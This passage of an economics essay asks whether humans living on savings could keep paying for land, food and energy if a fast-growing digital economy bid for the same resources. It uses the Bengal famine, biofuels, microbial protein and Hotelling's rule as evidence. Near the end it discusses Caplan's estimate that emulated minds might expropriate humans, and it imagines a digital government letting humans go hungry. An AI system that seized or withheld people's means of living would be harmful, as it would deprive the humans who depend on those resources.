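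The protection is cheap only for those who buy before the rent rises. Afterward, the same tenth costs $82,000. If investors expected the rise, the price would already be high, so land protects its owner mainly against increases they didn't expect. The land's rent must also rise with the price of food, so a mountain plot that nobody wants to farm or cover with solar panels wouldn't help. Homes and electricity would need similar protection, and each child would need another share of a field.

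Owning computing power may be a poor substitute. In one of Song's simulations, technology lets a fixed stock of computers do more and more work while demand stays the same, and their rent falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In another, the computers put a firm limit on total output, and their rent rises from about 446 to 607. So the advice to buy new kinds of capital works only if they remain scarce. Land is more likely to stay scarce, though a land tax could take its rent from the owner.

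People who own no land and little else can't protect themselves like this. Their food might come from a human landowner who would rather have the solar company's money. A landowner who wanted to help could rent the field to a farmer for $1,000, but would give up $40,000 a year to feed ten people.

### The Bengal famine

A famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, killed an estimated 800,000 to 3.8 million people in 1943 and 1944. To explain it, the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977) that people can starve even when there is enough food, if the labour or goods they sell no longer buy enough of it. He developed the argument in *Poverty and Famines* (1981).

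Most farm workers in Bengal earned money wages, which didn't keep up with prices during the wartime inflation. Sen used the records of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district to compare the daily wage with the price of rice. By May 1943 the price was more than five and a half times its December 1941 level, while the wage had risen by only 35%. A day's work bought less than a quarter as much rice as before, and the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much.

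The timing of wages made this harder to survive. Labourers earned much of their income during planting and harvest and lived on it for months afterwards. They received wages around December 1942, and rice prices then tripled by early summer. Someone retired on a fixed income or cash savings would have been exposed in the same way.

The city of Calcutta had up to a million workers making war supplies, and the government gave them priority for food. Sen observed that Calcutta's greater buying power drew grain out of the rest of Bengal. A survey of families in 386 villages recorded how many in each occupation became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944:

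| Occupation | Became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

This is what Deaton's test would predict. Peasants had rice to sell or eat, and sharecroppers kept part of the crop, so neither group depended on a money wage to buy rice. In another survey of five villages that Sen cites, the famine wiped out 40% of farm labourers' families and 6% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families.

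Sen's critics dispute whether there was enough food. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, shows that Bengal grew barely enough rice for subsistence even in normal years. In February 1943 a provincial minister put the year's production at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million. Officials blamed hoarding, but a search that summer found only 100,000 tons in large private stocks, about 1% of what the province needed. Peter Bowbrick objects, in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, that living costs rose about as fast in Bengal as elsewhere in India until a cyclone struck and trade between provinces stopped. He asks why, if wartime inflation caused the famine, it happened only in Bengal.

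The critics' version may fit a digital economy better. A company that covers wheat fields with solar panels reduces the harvest as well as raising the rent, so people would compete more for less food. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why fishermen became destitute seven times as often as peasants. We still need Sen's point about what each family had to sell.

Government decisions also contributed to the famine. Officials confiscated or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people so that the Japanese could not use them if they invaded, and many fishermen lost their livelihoods. When Britain's war cabinet heard pleas for grain in July 1943, it offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and a token shipment of up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Ceylon for instructions. In September it decided not to divert ships to bring more before the next harvest. Leo Amery,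 the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that, from the point of view of the war, Churchill might be right that starvation among already underfed Bengalis mattered less than starvation among Greeks.

People who could have sent food to Bengal knew about the famine but gave priority to other uses of the ships, so Bengal could starve without anyone planning it. A digital government could treat hungry humans the same way if it needed their fields for something it considered more urgent.

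The reference person would be in a much stronger position than a Bengali labourer. If the prices of all their necessities rose as much as the price of rice had by May 1943, they would need about $27,900 a year. Their capital earns $25,000 a year, and they could cover the difference from savings for decades. At those prices, a neighbour with no savings and a fixed payment of $6,000 a year could buy less than a quarter of what they needed.

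## How much land and energy does human life need?

The reference person could survive price rises like Bengal's, but digital industry might push prices much higher. How high depends on how much land and energy a human needs to survive, and on what digital companies would pay for the same land and energy.

### Why farmers must bid for the whole hectare

A hectare is a square of land 100 metres on each side. It comes with sunlight, usually some water, a way to carry off heat, and sometimes a power line nearby. The owner normally rents all of this to one tenant. Suppose a wheat farmer would pay $400 a year for the soil, sun and rain, and a data centre operator would pay $10,000 a year for the power line and cooling water. The farmer has no use for the power line, but she has to offer $10,000 to get the soil.

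American landowners already see something like this with grid batteries, which need a power line and a concrete base but no soil, sun or rain. AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026) reports that a third of the managers had received inquiries about battery sites, or signed options for them, in the first half of 2026. Of the seven managers who knew the base rent of a battery lease, three put it at $5,000 an acre or more (over $12,000 a hectare). Seven answers are too few for a reliable average, but they show that a grid connection can be worth far more than a crop.

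Owners can sometimes use or sell the resources of a piece of land separately. Some farmers graze sheep between rows of solar panels, and in parts of Australia and the western United States people can buy water rights without the land. A farmer can then pay only for what she needs. But with a separate water market, a data centre's demand for cooling water can also raise costs for farms far from any power line.

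### What a hectare earns under wheat and under panels

The world's average wheat harvest is 3.5 tonnes a hectare, based on figures in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021). At a round $200 a tonne, a hectare produces $700 of wheat a year. This is close to the average for all farmland, which is almost $900 a hectare according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025).

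Leger and colleagues also looked at 628 large solar farms. Solar cells can turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, but the median farm converted only 4.9% of the sunlight that fell on its land, because of gaps between the rows, dirt, heat and electrical losses. At a site that receives 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, this gives about 830 megawatt-hours per hectare. Even at $20 a megawatt-hour, a low price for solar power, the electricity would sell for $16,600, about 24 times as much as the wheat.

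Most of that money pays for panels and equipment, so rents differ much less than sales. US cropland rent averaged $160 an acre (about $400 a hectare) in 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *US cropland tops 6000 per acre for first time in 2026* (2026). No manager in the AgriNews survey reported a solar lease below $1,000 an acre (about $2,500 a hectare), and more than a third reported $2,000 or more. Solar companies therefore pay at least six times the average crop rent for the sites they choose, but a farm far from the grid may never get an offer.

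If solar companies compete for sites, the rent they can pay is

R = E × (p − k)

where E is the electricity a hectare produces in a year, p is its price per megawatt-hour, and k is the cost of producing a megawatt-hour before rent. With a rent of $2,500, E at 830 and p at $20, k is about $17. If the price of power doubles to $40 and k stays the same, the rent rises to about $19,000, nearly eight times as much. Rent is what remains after the other costs, so a shortage of electricity can have a much larger effect on the price of land than on the price of electricity itself.

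Data centres can outbid solar companies for a building plot, but they need little land compared with the solar panels that power them. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which takes over 1,000 hectares of panels to generate, while the building itself might fit on ten. So if digital industry runs on sunlight, the rent that solar companies can pay affects food prices more than the rent that data centres can pay.

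### The land in a diet

The wheat yields in Leger and colleagues work out to about 1,390 kilocalories per square metre a year. A person who eats 2,300 kilocalories a day needs about 840,000 a year, or some 600 square metres (0.06 hectares) of wheat. Humans actually use about ten times as much land. FAO counts 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, about 0.6 hectares per person, and two thirds of it is pasture.

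The amount of land needed to feed a person depends mostly on how much meat and milk they consume. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil calculated in 2002 that an almost entirely vegetarian diet needs no more than 0.08 hectares of intensively farmed cropland, while a typical Western diet needs up to 0.4. Ensia (2016) reports an estimate of 1.08 hectares for what Americans eat. This table shows the rent a person would have to pay for the land each diet needs.

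| Diet | Hectares per person | Yearly rent at $1,000 a hectare | Yearly rent at $10,000 a hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat alone | 0.06 | $60 | $600 |
| Almost entirely vegetarian | 0.08 | $80 | $800 |
| Western, cropland only | 0.4 | $400 | $4,000 |
| World average, with pasture | 0.6 | $600 | $6,000 |
| American | 1.08 | $1,080 | $10,800 |

The reference person spends $5,000 a year on all necessities. At $1,000 a hectare, the land for a wheat diet costs about 1% of that. At $10,000 a hectare, it costs 12%, but the land for today's average diet costs more than $5,000. If land became expensive, people would therefore have to give up beef and milk long before bread.

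People could feed themselves on much less land. According to Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021), farmland could shrink from 4.1 billion hectares to 1 billion if everyone stopped eating animal products. People would need beans for the amino acids that cereals lack and supplements for vitamin B12, which plants don't supply, but both would take little land to produce.

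If power sells for $20 a megawatt-hour, a solar company can pay at most $16,600 a hectare in rent each year, even if its panels are free. The land for a wheat diet would then cost at most about $1,000 a year. Rents high enough to starve the reference person would require much more expensive electricity, or another use of the land that earns far more than solar panels.

### When cars bid for maize

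People have already had to compete with fuel makers for crops. Ethanol makers turn maize into fuel for cars. When oil is expensive, they will pay up to the value of the fuel from a tonne of maize, minus the cost of making it, so sellers won't accept less for maize sold as food. In the years before 2008, the United States and the European Union added to this demand with subsidies and rules requiring biofuel in petrol and diesel.

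Food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, and economists disagree about how much biofuels contributed. Donald Mitchell of the World Bank, in *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (2008), found that the price of internationally traded food had risen by 130% since the start of 2002. He attributed 70% to 75% of the rise to biofuels and their consequences. Mark Rosegrant of the International Food Policy Research Institute, in *Biofuels and Grain Prices* (2008), attributed 30% of the rise in average grain prices between 2000 and 2007 to the faster growth of biofuel demand. Edward Lazear, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate in 2008 that maize ethanol accounted for about 3% of the past year's rise in world food prices.

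These estimates measure different things. Lazear counted only ethanol from maize and estimated its effect on the price of all food. Rosegrant modeled what grain would have cost if biofuel demand had kept growing at its earlier pace. Mitchell subtracted the effect of higher energy costs and a weaker dollar, then attributed most of the remaining price increase to biofuels, including the effects of export bans and speculation that he thought biofuels had triggered. His figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate. If he was right, biofuels nearly doubled the price of traded food in six years.

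Diverting a small share of grain can raise its price a lot because people cut back so little when it gets more expensive. With a price elasticity of 0.2, taking 5% of the harvest for fuel raises the price by about 29% until farmers grow more. According to Our World in Data, 11% of the world's cereals go to industrial uses, mainly biofuels. This hasn't necessarily doubled the price of grain, because farmers have had years to expand production. They wouldn't have that long to respond to a digital economy that doubled every month.

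The politicians who required biofuel were trying to help farmers, reduce oil imports and cut emissions. Ethanol makers didn't want anyone to go hungry, and most drivers didn't know they were competing for maize with people who relied on it for food.

### Can food do without fields?

Leger and colleagues examined a way to make food from electricity. Solar panels power a machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Bacteria in a tank grow on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide taken from the air. A factory then dries the bacteria. To make human food, it also extracts the protein, because eating too much of the bacteria's genetic material can cause gout.

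Some energy is lost at each step. About two thirds of the electricity goes into splitting water, and the rest captures carbon dioxide, runs the tanks and processes the product. The hydrogen holds 70% of the energy that went into making it, the bacteria keep 32% of that, and the protein keeps about 55% of what the bacteria stored. Multiplying these together,

0.67 × 0.70 × 0.32 × 0.55 ≈ 0.08

so about 8% of the electricity ends up as energy in food.

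In a sunny place, one hectare of panels could supply enough protein for more than 500 people, compared with 40 for a hectare of soybeans. The advantage in calories is smaller. That protein, 15 tonnes in total, contains enough energy for about 70 people, while a hectare of wheat feeds about 17. People would also need fats and carbohydrates, and Leger and colleagues note that some bacteria make the main fats in palm oil.

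The larger advantage is that panels and tanks don't need soil, so they don't have to compete with crops for land. Leger and colleagues suggest putting them in deserts and cities. But a protein factory needs many of the same things as a data centre, and it has to compete for grid connections. According to Food Engineering's *Solar Foods Selects Site for Second Solein Factory* (2026), the Finnish company Solar Foods chose its next site for the electricity supply, the price of renewable energy, the water infrastructure and a heating network that could take the factory's waste heat.

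Producers had achieved very little of this by 2026. Solar Foods makes a yellow protein powder called Solein from bacteria that grow on hydrogen. Food Ingredients First's *Solar Foods’ Solein gains positive EFSA opinion as Fazer prepares EU launch* (2026) reports that the company designed its first factory to produce 160 tonnes a year and aimed for 230 tonnes in 2026. At 80 grams of protein a day, 160 tonnes would meet at most 5,500 people's needs. A second factory would start at 3,200 tonnes a year in late 2028 and later double its output, but the company has yet to secure the customers and money to build it.

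Sales are smaller still. Solar Foods' *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026) lists revenue of €0.1 million and an operating loss of €6.8 million. A protein drink mix, the first American consumer product with Solein, went on sale during those six months. European regulators took more than five years to conclude that Solein was safe, and the company doesn't expect permission to sell it in the European Union until 2027.

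### What food from electricity would cost

A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose food factories turn 5% of their electricity into food energy. This is below the 8% that Leger and colleagues calculated, which leaves some room for losses in storage and in the kitchen. Feeding one person then takes a constant 2,000 watts of electricity, or 17.5 megawatt-hours a year. At $20 a megawatt-hour, that costs $350 a year.

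Leger and colleagues roughly estimate that microbial protein would cost $4 to $5 per kilogram, including equipment. If a whole diet cost the same per calorie, it would cost $750 to $950 a year. Soybean meal provides a kilogram of protein for about $1, so microbes won't replace fields while land is cheap.

Electricity has a large effect on the price of protein made with waste gas from biogas plants. *Assessing the potential for up‐cycling recovered resources from anaerobic digestion* estimates that hydrogen accounts for 67% of the protein's cost, and most of the cost of making hydrogen is electricity.

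If power cost $200 a megawatt-hour, the electricity needed to produce a year's food would cost $3,500 instead of $350. The reference person could easily afford the extra $3,150, but the neighbour who lives on a fixed $6,000 a year couldn't, because necessities already take $5,000. Heating, cooling and pumped water would also cost more. Data centres already contribute to higher household bills in PJM, the largest American power grid. The price of reserve capacity there rose from $270 to $329 a megawatt-day for the year from June 2026, and PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1% to 5%.

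Microbes help most when power is expensive. If power stayed at $200 a megawatt-hour and panels cost no more than before, a solar company could pay about $152,000 a year to rent a hectare. The land for a wheat diet would then cost about $9,100 a year, while the electricity for a microbial diet would cost $3,500. This is because the wheat needs 600 square metres that could otherwise hold panels, while the microbes need the output of only about 210 square metres of panels. So people could pay much less than farmland rents alone would suggest, but the cost of their food would still rise with the price of energy.

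Feeding ten billion people this way would take 20 terawatts of electricity, about as much as all the energy humans use today and nearly six times their present electricity use. The panels would cover about 210 million hectares. FAO counts 4.15 billion hectares of desert, ice, barren and built-up land, so there is enough room, but building the panels would be an enormous job.

Better technology could reduce the energy needed. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production*, a modelling study, finds that microbes could in theory make a kilogram of amino acids, the building blocks of protein, with as little as 64 megajoules of electricity. That conversion rate, about 26%, would cut the 2,000 watts per person to under 400. Even a perfect process would have to deliver 100 watts per person. A digital mind that ran on 10 watts could still outbid a human for that power if both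 had the same income.

### Could digital demand go elsewhere?

Digital industry will not use farmland if it can find cheaper land. Solar panels covering a billion hectares of the world's desert and barren land would produce about 95 terawatts, almost five times current global energy use. Combined human and machine energy use would take more than 50 years to reach that level if it grew 3% a year, but ten weeks if it doubled every month, as Hanson's emulation economy does.

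After the deserts, solar companies could build at sea, which covers about 36 billion hectares, more than seven times the area of farmland. Cold seawater could be used for cooling, but salt and storms damage equipment. If a megawatt-hour from floating panels cost $30 more than one from panels on a field, a solar company would pay up to about $25,000 a year for a hectare of field to avoid building at sea. At that price, the land for a wheat diet would cost at most $1,500 a year. The reference person could afford that, but not the land for an American diet.

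Nuclear power needs far less land than solar. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces as much electricity as 9,500 hectares of panels, on a site of perhaps a few hundred hectares. Power from recent reactors in Europe and the United States has cost well over $100 a megawatt-hour, partly because the reactors took so long to build. If digital engineers could build reactors that produced power for $100 a megawatt-hour, and the law let them build enough, the price of power couldn't stay much above that. At $100, the electricity to make a year of food from microbes would cost $1,750.

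Space has by far the most energy, although, as Yudkowsky argued, that is no reason for digital minds to spare the sunlight that reaches Earth. A panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives about seven times as much energy a year as one on the ground. The main obstacle is the cost of launch. Suppose each kilowatt of computing needs 20 kilograms of panels, chips and radiators. At $1,500 a kilogram, near the low end of today's prices, launching them costs $30,000. With a 5% return on capital, this adds about $170 to the cost of each megawatt-hour used. At $100 a kilogram, it would add $11, and many digital companies might prefer orbit to bidding for farmland.

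Fast minds would have a reason to stay on Earth, because signal delays would feel longer to them. A signal takes about 3.3 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometres up and back. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, that delay would feel like more than three seconds, and each reply from someone on the Moon would seem to take more than 40 minutes. Emulations who worked closely together would pay extra to live in the same city, as Hanson expects. Slow work that needs little contact could move to orbit first, leaving more of the Earth's power for everyone else.

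### The heat that remains

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Humans now release about 20 terawatts, which averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At that ratio, energy use would have to grow about thirtyfold for its heat to warm the Earth by 1°C, and a hundredfold for 3°C. Thirtyfold growth would take about 115 years at 3% a year, or five months if energy use doubled every month.

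How much our energy use warms the Earth depends on the source. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, although they absorb more of it than pale desert sand does. Nuclear reactors release heat that would have stayed in their fuel, and satellites that beamed power down would bring in sunlight that would have missed the planet. Both would relieve the shortage of land but could make the heat worse. Computing in orbit avoids the problem if the machines stay there, because their radiators send the heat into space.

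Feeding people would add little warming. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so using them to power the production of microbial food for ten billion people would release about 60 terawatts of heat, three times what humans release today. That would warm the Earth by about 0.1°C. The danger of overheating comes from digital industry, which could keep growing long after humans had enough to eat.

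Heat also differs from land because companies can release it without paying the people it affects. A solar company must outbid a farmer to get her field, but a data centre can warm the air over that field for free unless a law limits or taxes the heat. Digital minds would have some reason to pass such a law, since hot surroundings make chips harder to cool, but chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. Humans can't survive for long once the wet-bulb temperature, which measures heat and humidity together, passes about 35°C. A factory could still make food for them from microbes in that climate, but they would have to stay in cooled rooms and pay for the power.

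## Can small losses add up to ruin?

Even with power at $200 a megawatt-hour, the reference person could afford a year's food from microbes. But they and their children will have to eat every year. Whether the money lasts depends on how fast the price of necessities rises compared with how fast their savings grow.

### How much pays for necessities forever?

Let c be the first year's cost of necessities, g the yearly growth of their price, and r the return on capital. Both rates are after general inflation and compound continuously. In t years the bill will be c × exp(gt). A dollar invested today will have grown to exp(rt) by then, so paying that bill takes

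c × exp(−(r − g)t)

of today's money. If the price grows 3% a year, for example, the $5,000 bill will be about $22,400 in 50 years, but $1,840 invested today at 5% will cover it. Adding up these sums for every future year gives

wealth needed = c/(r − g)

as long as r is larger than g. This table uses the reference person's 5% return, and assumes that they buy only necessities and reinvest the rest.

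| Yearly growth of necessity prices | Wealth needed | How long $500,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | Forever |
| 3% | $250,000 | Forever |
| 4% | $500,000 | Forever, with nothing to spare |
| 5% | No finite sum is enough | 100 years |
| 6% | No finite sum is enough | About 69 years |

At 5%, each future bill takes $5,000 of today's money, so $500,000 pays for 100 of them. Even in the last case, the money would last someone with 60 years left to live, though their heirs would run out.

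Someone who looked only at their account would find the trouble hard to see coming, because their balance would rise for most of the time before the money ran out. In the 6% case, the person starts with $25,000 of income and a $5,000 bill for necessities, so their balance grows for 51 years and reaches $2.1 million. By then necessities cost $107,000 a year, as much as the capital earns, and 18 years later the money is gone.

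### A higher price or a rising one

If prices are otherwise stable, a one-time 1% price increase raises the wealth needed by $1,000, while a 1% increase every year raises it by $25,000. If prices already grow 4% a year, an extra percentage point of annual growth means that someone who would have had just enough wealth will never have enough.

A single markup also costs more when prices are growing. If prices grow 3% a year, a one-time doubling costs the reference person $250,000 of wealth instead of $100,000. At 4% growth, a doubling makes their money run out after 69 years instead of lasting forever.

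Sellers would find it hard to keep raising a markup, because a bigger markup attracts more rivals and gives customers more reason to set up a cooperative. Cheap computing may not make rents grow endlessly either. In Song's model, where people initially spend 40 on the automated good and 60 on land, land rent can never exceed 100, even if the automated good becomes free. Rent can keep growing only if the supply of the ordinary good grows too. So the losses most likely to end in ruin come from scarce inputs in an economy that keeps growing.

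### Can savings keep up with land rent?

If landowners receive a fixed share of all income, as in Barnett's formula, rent grows at the same rate as the economy, G. Savings then keep ahead of rent if r is larger than G.

A human who earns the same return as other investors should be able to keep up with rent in the long run, provided that investors look far ahead. An investor can value a field with the same formula that gives the cost of a lifetime of food. If the field earns $1,000 a year, other investments return 5% and rent grows 4% a year, the field is worth $1,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04) = $100,000. If investors expected rent to grow 5% forever, no price would be too high. They would sell shares to buy land, which would make shares cheaper and raise the return on shares until it exceeded the growth of rent.

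Rent may even grow more slowly than the economy. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) shows that this happens when the productivity of other inputs grows faster than that of land and producers can easily substitute those inputs for land. The paper measures this ease by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, if land's productivity stays constant while that of everything else grows 4% a year, rent eventually grows only 2% a year. The share of American workers employed in farming has fallen greatly over three centuries as incomes have risen.

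According to *Leverage, Endogenous Unbalanced Growth, and Asset Price Bubbles* (2022), estimates of the elasticity of substitution between land and buildings in housing are typically above 1. Builders can add another floor when land gets expensive, but stacking solar panels doesn't capture more sunlight. These estimates are therefore more useful for predicting the price of shelter than the price of energy.

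Hirano and Toda also find that land prices keep up with incomes even when rents don't, because people go on saving by buying land. A human who waited to buy a field as protection might have to pay a price that had grown with the economy, even if the field's rent hadn't.

The opposite could happen if land became the main bottleneck. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. He presumes it will approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though it may stay low for a long time first. A rise from 5% to 100% would make rents grow twentyfold relative to the economy, or an extra 3% a year over a century. Rents couldn't outgrow the economy after that, since landowners can't receive more than all the income, but they could ruin people before reaching that limit.

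Suppose the economy grows 4% a year, savings earn 5%, and rents grow 7% for a century and 4% after that. If $100 of the reference person's yearly spending on necessities initially goes to land rent, and the price of the rest stays the same, they need about $204,000 in savings to pay for their necessities forever. If $1,000 goes to land rent, they need over $1.1 million, and their $500,000 runs out after about 115 years. A family that eats wheat instead of beef could therefore remain solvent for much longer, because wheat takes less land to produce.

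### Hotelling's rule

Some necessities come from stocks that run down with use, such as oil, the phosphate rock in fertiliser, or groundwater that refills very slowly. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how their prices should change over time. The owner of an oil well can sell a barrel today and invest the profit, which is the price minus the cost of extraction, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. If the profit on a barrel grew more slowly than the interest rate, owners would rush to sell now, which would lower today's price and leave less oil for later. If the profit grew faster, they would all wait. The market settles only when the profit on a barrel rises at the interest rate.

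So this part of the price grows exactly as fast as savings, as in the 5% row of the table. No finite sum of money can buy a fixed amount of oil every year forever, because any finite stock would eventually run out.

The price customers pay should rise more slowly than interest. If a barrel sells for $60 and costs $20 to extract, the owner's $40 margin grows to $42 after a year at 5%. If extraction still costs $20, the barrel then sells for $62, a rise of 3.3%. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, explains that the owner's margin also grows more slowly than interest if extraction gets harder as the best deposits run out.

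Past prices don't fit the rule well. Livernois reviews a study of the prices of eleven metals and fuels between 1870 and 1990. It found more downward than upward trends, and no price that clearly rose throughout. Nearly all of these prices rose steeply between 2001 and 2007, crude oil by 16% a year, but Livernois thought it unwise to expect that to continue.

Better technology explains part of the difference. Livernois cites an estimate that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen about 22% a year without new methods, but it rose about 2.7%. Digital engineers might do better, though an economy that doubled every month would also use up deposits far faster than any in these records. Unlike oil, sunlight doesn't run out when people use it, so Hotelling's rule would apply to less of what humans need if the economy ran on solar power.

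Long-run price trends also depend on how inflation is measured. Livernois describes research in which the price of copper fell from 1870 to 2000 after the usual adjustment for inflation, but rose when researchers corrected a known bias in the price index. This matters less for the reference person, because the correction would raise the measured growth of prices and the measured return on their savings equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

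### What else drains the money

The reference person probably wants to buy more than necessities. If they spend another $20,000 a year on other things, sustaining that takes $400,000 of their capital. The remaining $100,000 is enough for necessities only if prices never rise. If prices rise by just 1% a year and they don't cut back, their money runs out after about 65 years.

Fees and taxes reduce r. An annual fee of 1% of the capital and a 20% tax on the 5% return would leave the person with a 3% return. Since only the gap between r and g matters, losing those two points has the same effect as prices growing two points faster. The money would then last 100 years if prices grew 3% a year, and 69 years if they grew 4%.

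People may also earn less than the market return because they can't buy the best investments. Beren notes that ordinary index funds hold mostly established companies and miss start-ups, where much of the growth in an economic revolution happens. Savers can reach some start-ups through pension funds and venture capital, but each middleman takes a cut. According to Trammell, the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

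Trammell expects interest rates under full automation to be many times 5%, which would make a 1% fee trivial. Being shut out of the best investments would then cost much more than fees would. A person who earned 5% on an old house while land rents grew 20% a year would be far worse off than someone who paid high fees on a fund that earned 30%. Cheap digital advisers could help small savers find better investments, but not if those investments are open only to large investors.

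When Beren compared humans to the landowners whom industrialists overtook, one reader replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that we notice only the families that survived. Both could be right, since a family can lose most of its share of the economy and remain comfortable, as long as the price of what it needs doesn't rise at the same rate.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson restates his estimate that the fraction of income humans control would slowly fall. Caplan disagrees because he thinks emulations would be slaves who own nothing. If Hanson is right and land rent keeps up with the economy, total human income would fall behind land rent. Humans could prevent this by spending less if they earned the market return, but not if their returns were lower than the economy's growth rate.

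Children divide whatever is left of a family's wealth. If every couple has three children and a generation lasts 30 years, the number of people who depend on that wealth grows about 1.35% a year, which works like a further rise in prices. With necessity prices growing 3% a year, a family needs $250,000 for each person alive today if every couple has two children, and about $770,000 if every couple has three. If every couple has four, no finite sum is enough.

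In the past, the children of a bankrupt family could work and save. Trammell points out that after full automation, a family that spends its capital can almost never recover. He expects more people to put their wealth in trusts that limit how fast heirs can spend it, and suggests that governments might even have to cap spending.

### Caplan's hundred generations

Small risks of losing everything at once can also add up, as in Caplan's worry about repeated conflict. In his 2016 review of Hanson's book on Econlib, he supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and put the chance per human year at around 40%. That is correct if a hundred generations pass in a year, since

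1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and could say little about what would follow the age of emulations, which would last a year or two. Caplan responded on Econlib that humans would then probably be wiped out within a year, and asked what was wrong with his argument. Hanson's reply didn't address the arithmetic, and his hope isn't reasonable even for a short era, because at 39% a year humans would have only about a 37% chance of getting through two years.

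Hanson could have questioned the number of generations. If a generation lasts as long as a typical emulation's career, about five calendar weeks, only ten pass in a year. The risk is then about 5%. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, the risk is about 18%.

Caplan's figure also depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the settlement between humans and emulations is completely stable, and a 10% chance that it is fragile and carries a 5% risk per generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the total over a hundred generations is only about 10%.

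Caplan thinks the risk would probably grow instead. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicts that emulations would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, which would make conflict between the groups more likely. If the risk per generation rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over a hundred generations, the cumulative risk would be about 63%. We can't choose between these figures without knowing whether peace strengthens the settlement or gives the two groups time to grow apart.

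Price rises are unlikely to be independent from year to year either. If rents outgrow savings this year because digital industry is short of land, they will probably do so next year too. Suppose necessity prices are equally likely to grow 3% or 7% a year forever. At the average rate of 5%, the reference person's money would last a century. At 3% it would last forever, but at 7% it would run out after 55 years.

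### Would humans have time to respond?

Digital sellers could change their prices every second, but that alone wouldn't make them rise more over a year. Rents rise as companies find profitable uses for land, and companies need time to build solar panels and factories however fast their managers think. Caplan believes that political and physical bottlenecks would stop the economy from doubling even once a year. If so, many generations of emulations could pass while rents rose slowly. Hanson replies that people overcame similar obstacles when they moved from foraging to farming and then to industry.

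If the whole economy sped up, savings and prices could both grow faster. This table compares the original case, with its 5% return, to one where the return and the growth of necessity prices are both a hundred times higher.

| | 5% return | 500% return |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth needed if prices grow four fifths as fast as savings | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Time until $500,000 runs out if they grow equally fast | 100 years | 100 years |
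| Time until $500,000 runs out if prices grow six fifths as fast | 69 years | 4.6 years |
| Time from the highest balance to zero in that last case | 18 years | 67 days |

Speed therefore makes a safe person much safer and ruins others much sooner. In the fast version of the last case, someone who waited for their balance to fall would have about two months to act. Britain's war cabinet took about as long to decide against diverting more ships after hearing pleas for grain for Bengal. Someone who compared the growth of food prices with the return on their savings would have more than four years. They could also tell a digital agent to make that comparison every day and buy farmland or long-term food contracts as soon as price growth exceeded that return.

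Governments might struggle to raise money for humans once a squeeze had begun. Trammell imagines an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at 100%.

Land can't be moved out of a country to avoid tax, so a government could tax land rent and use the money to guarantee every human a payment that rose with the price of food. Trammell warns that taxes on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of income today. But in an economy that produced $100,000 trillion a year, 5% would be a hundred times what ten billion people need for necessities at cost. The government would have to pass the law early, though, since a digital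 majority might not vote for it later.
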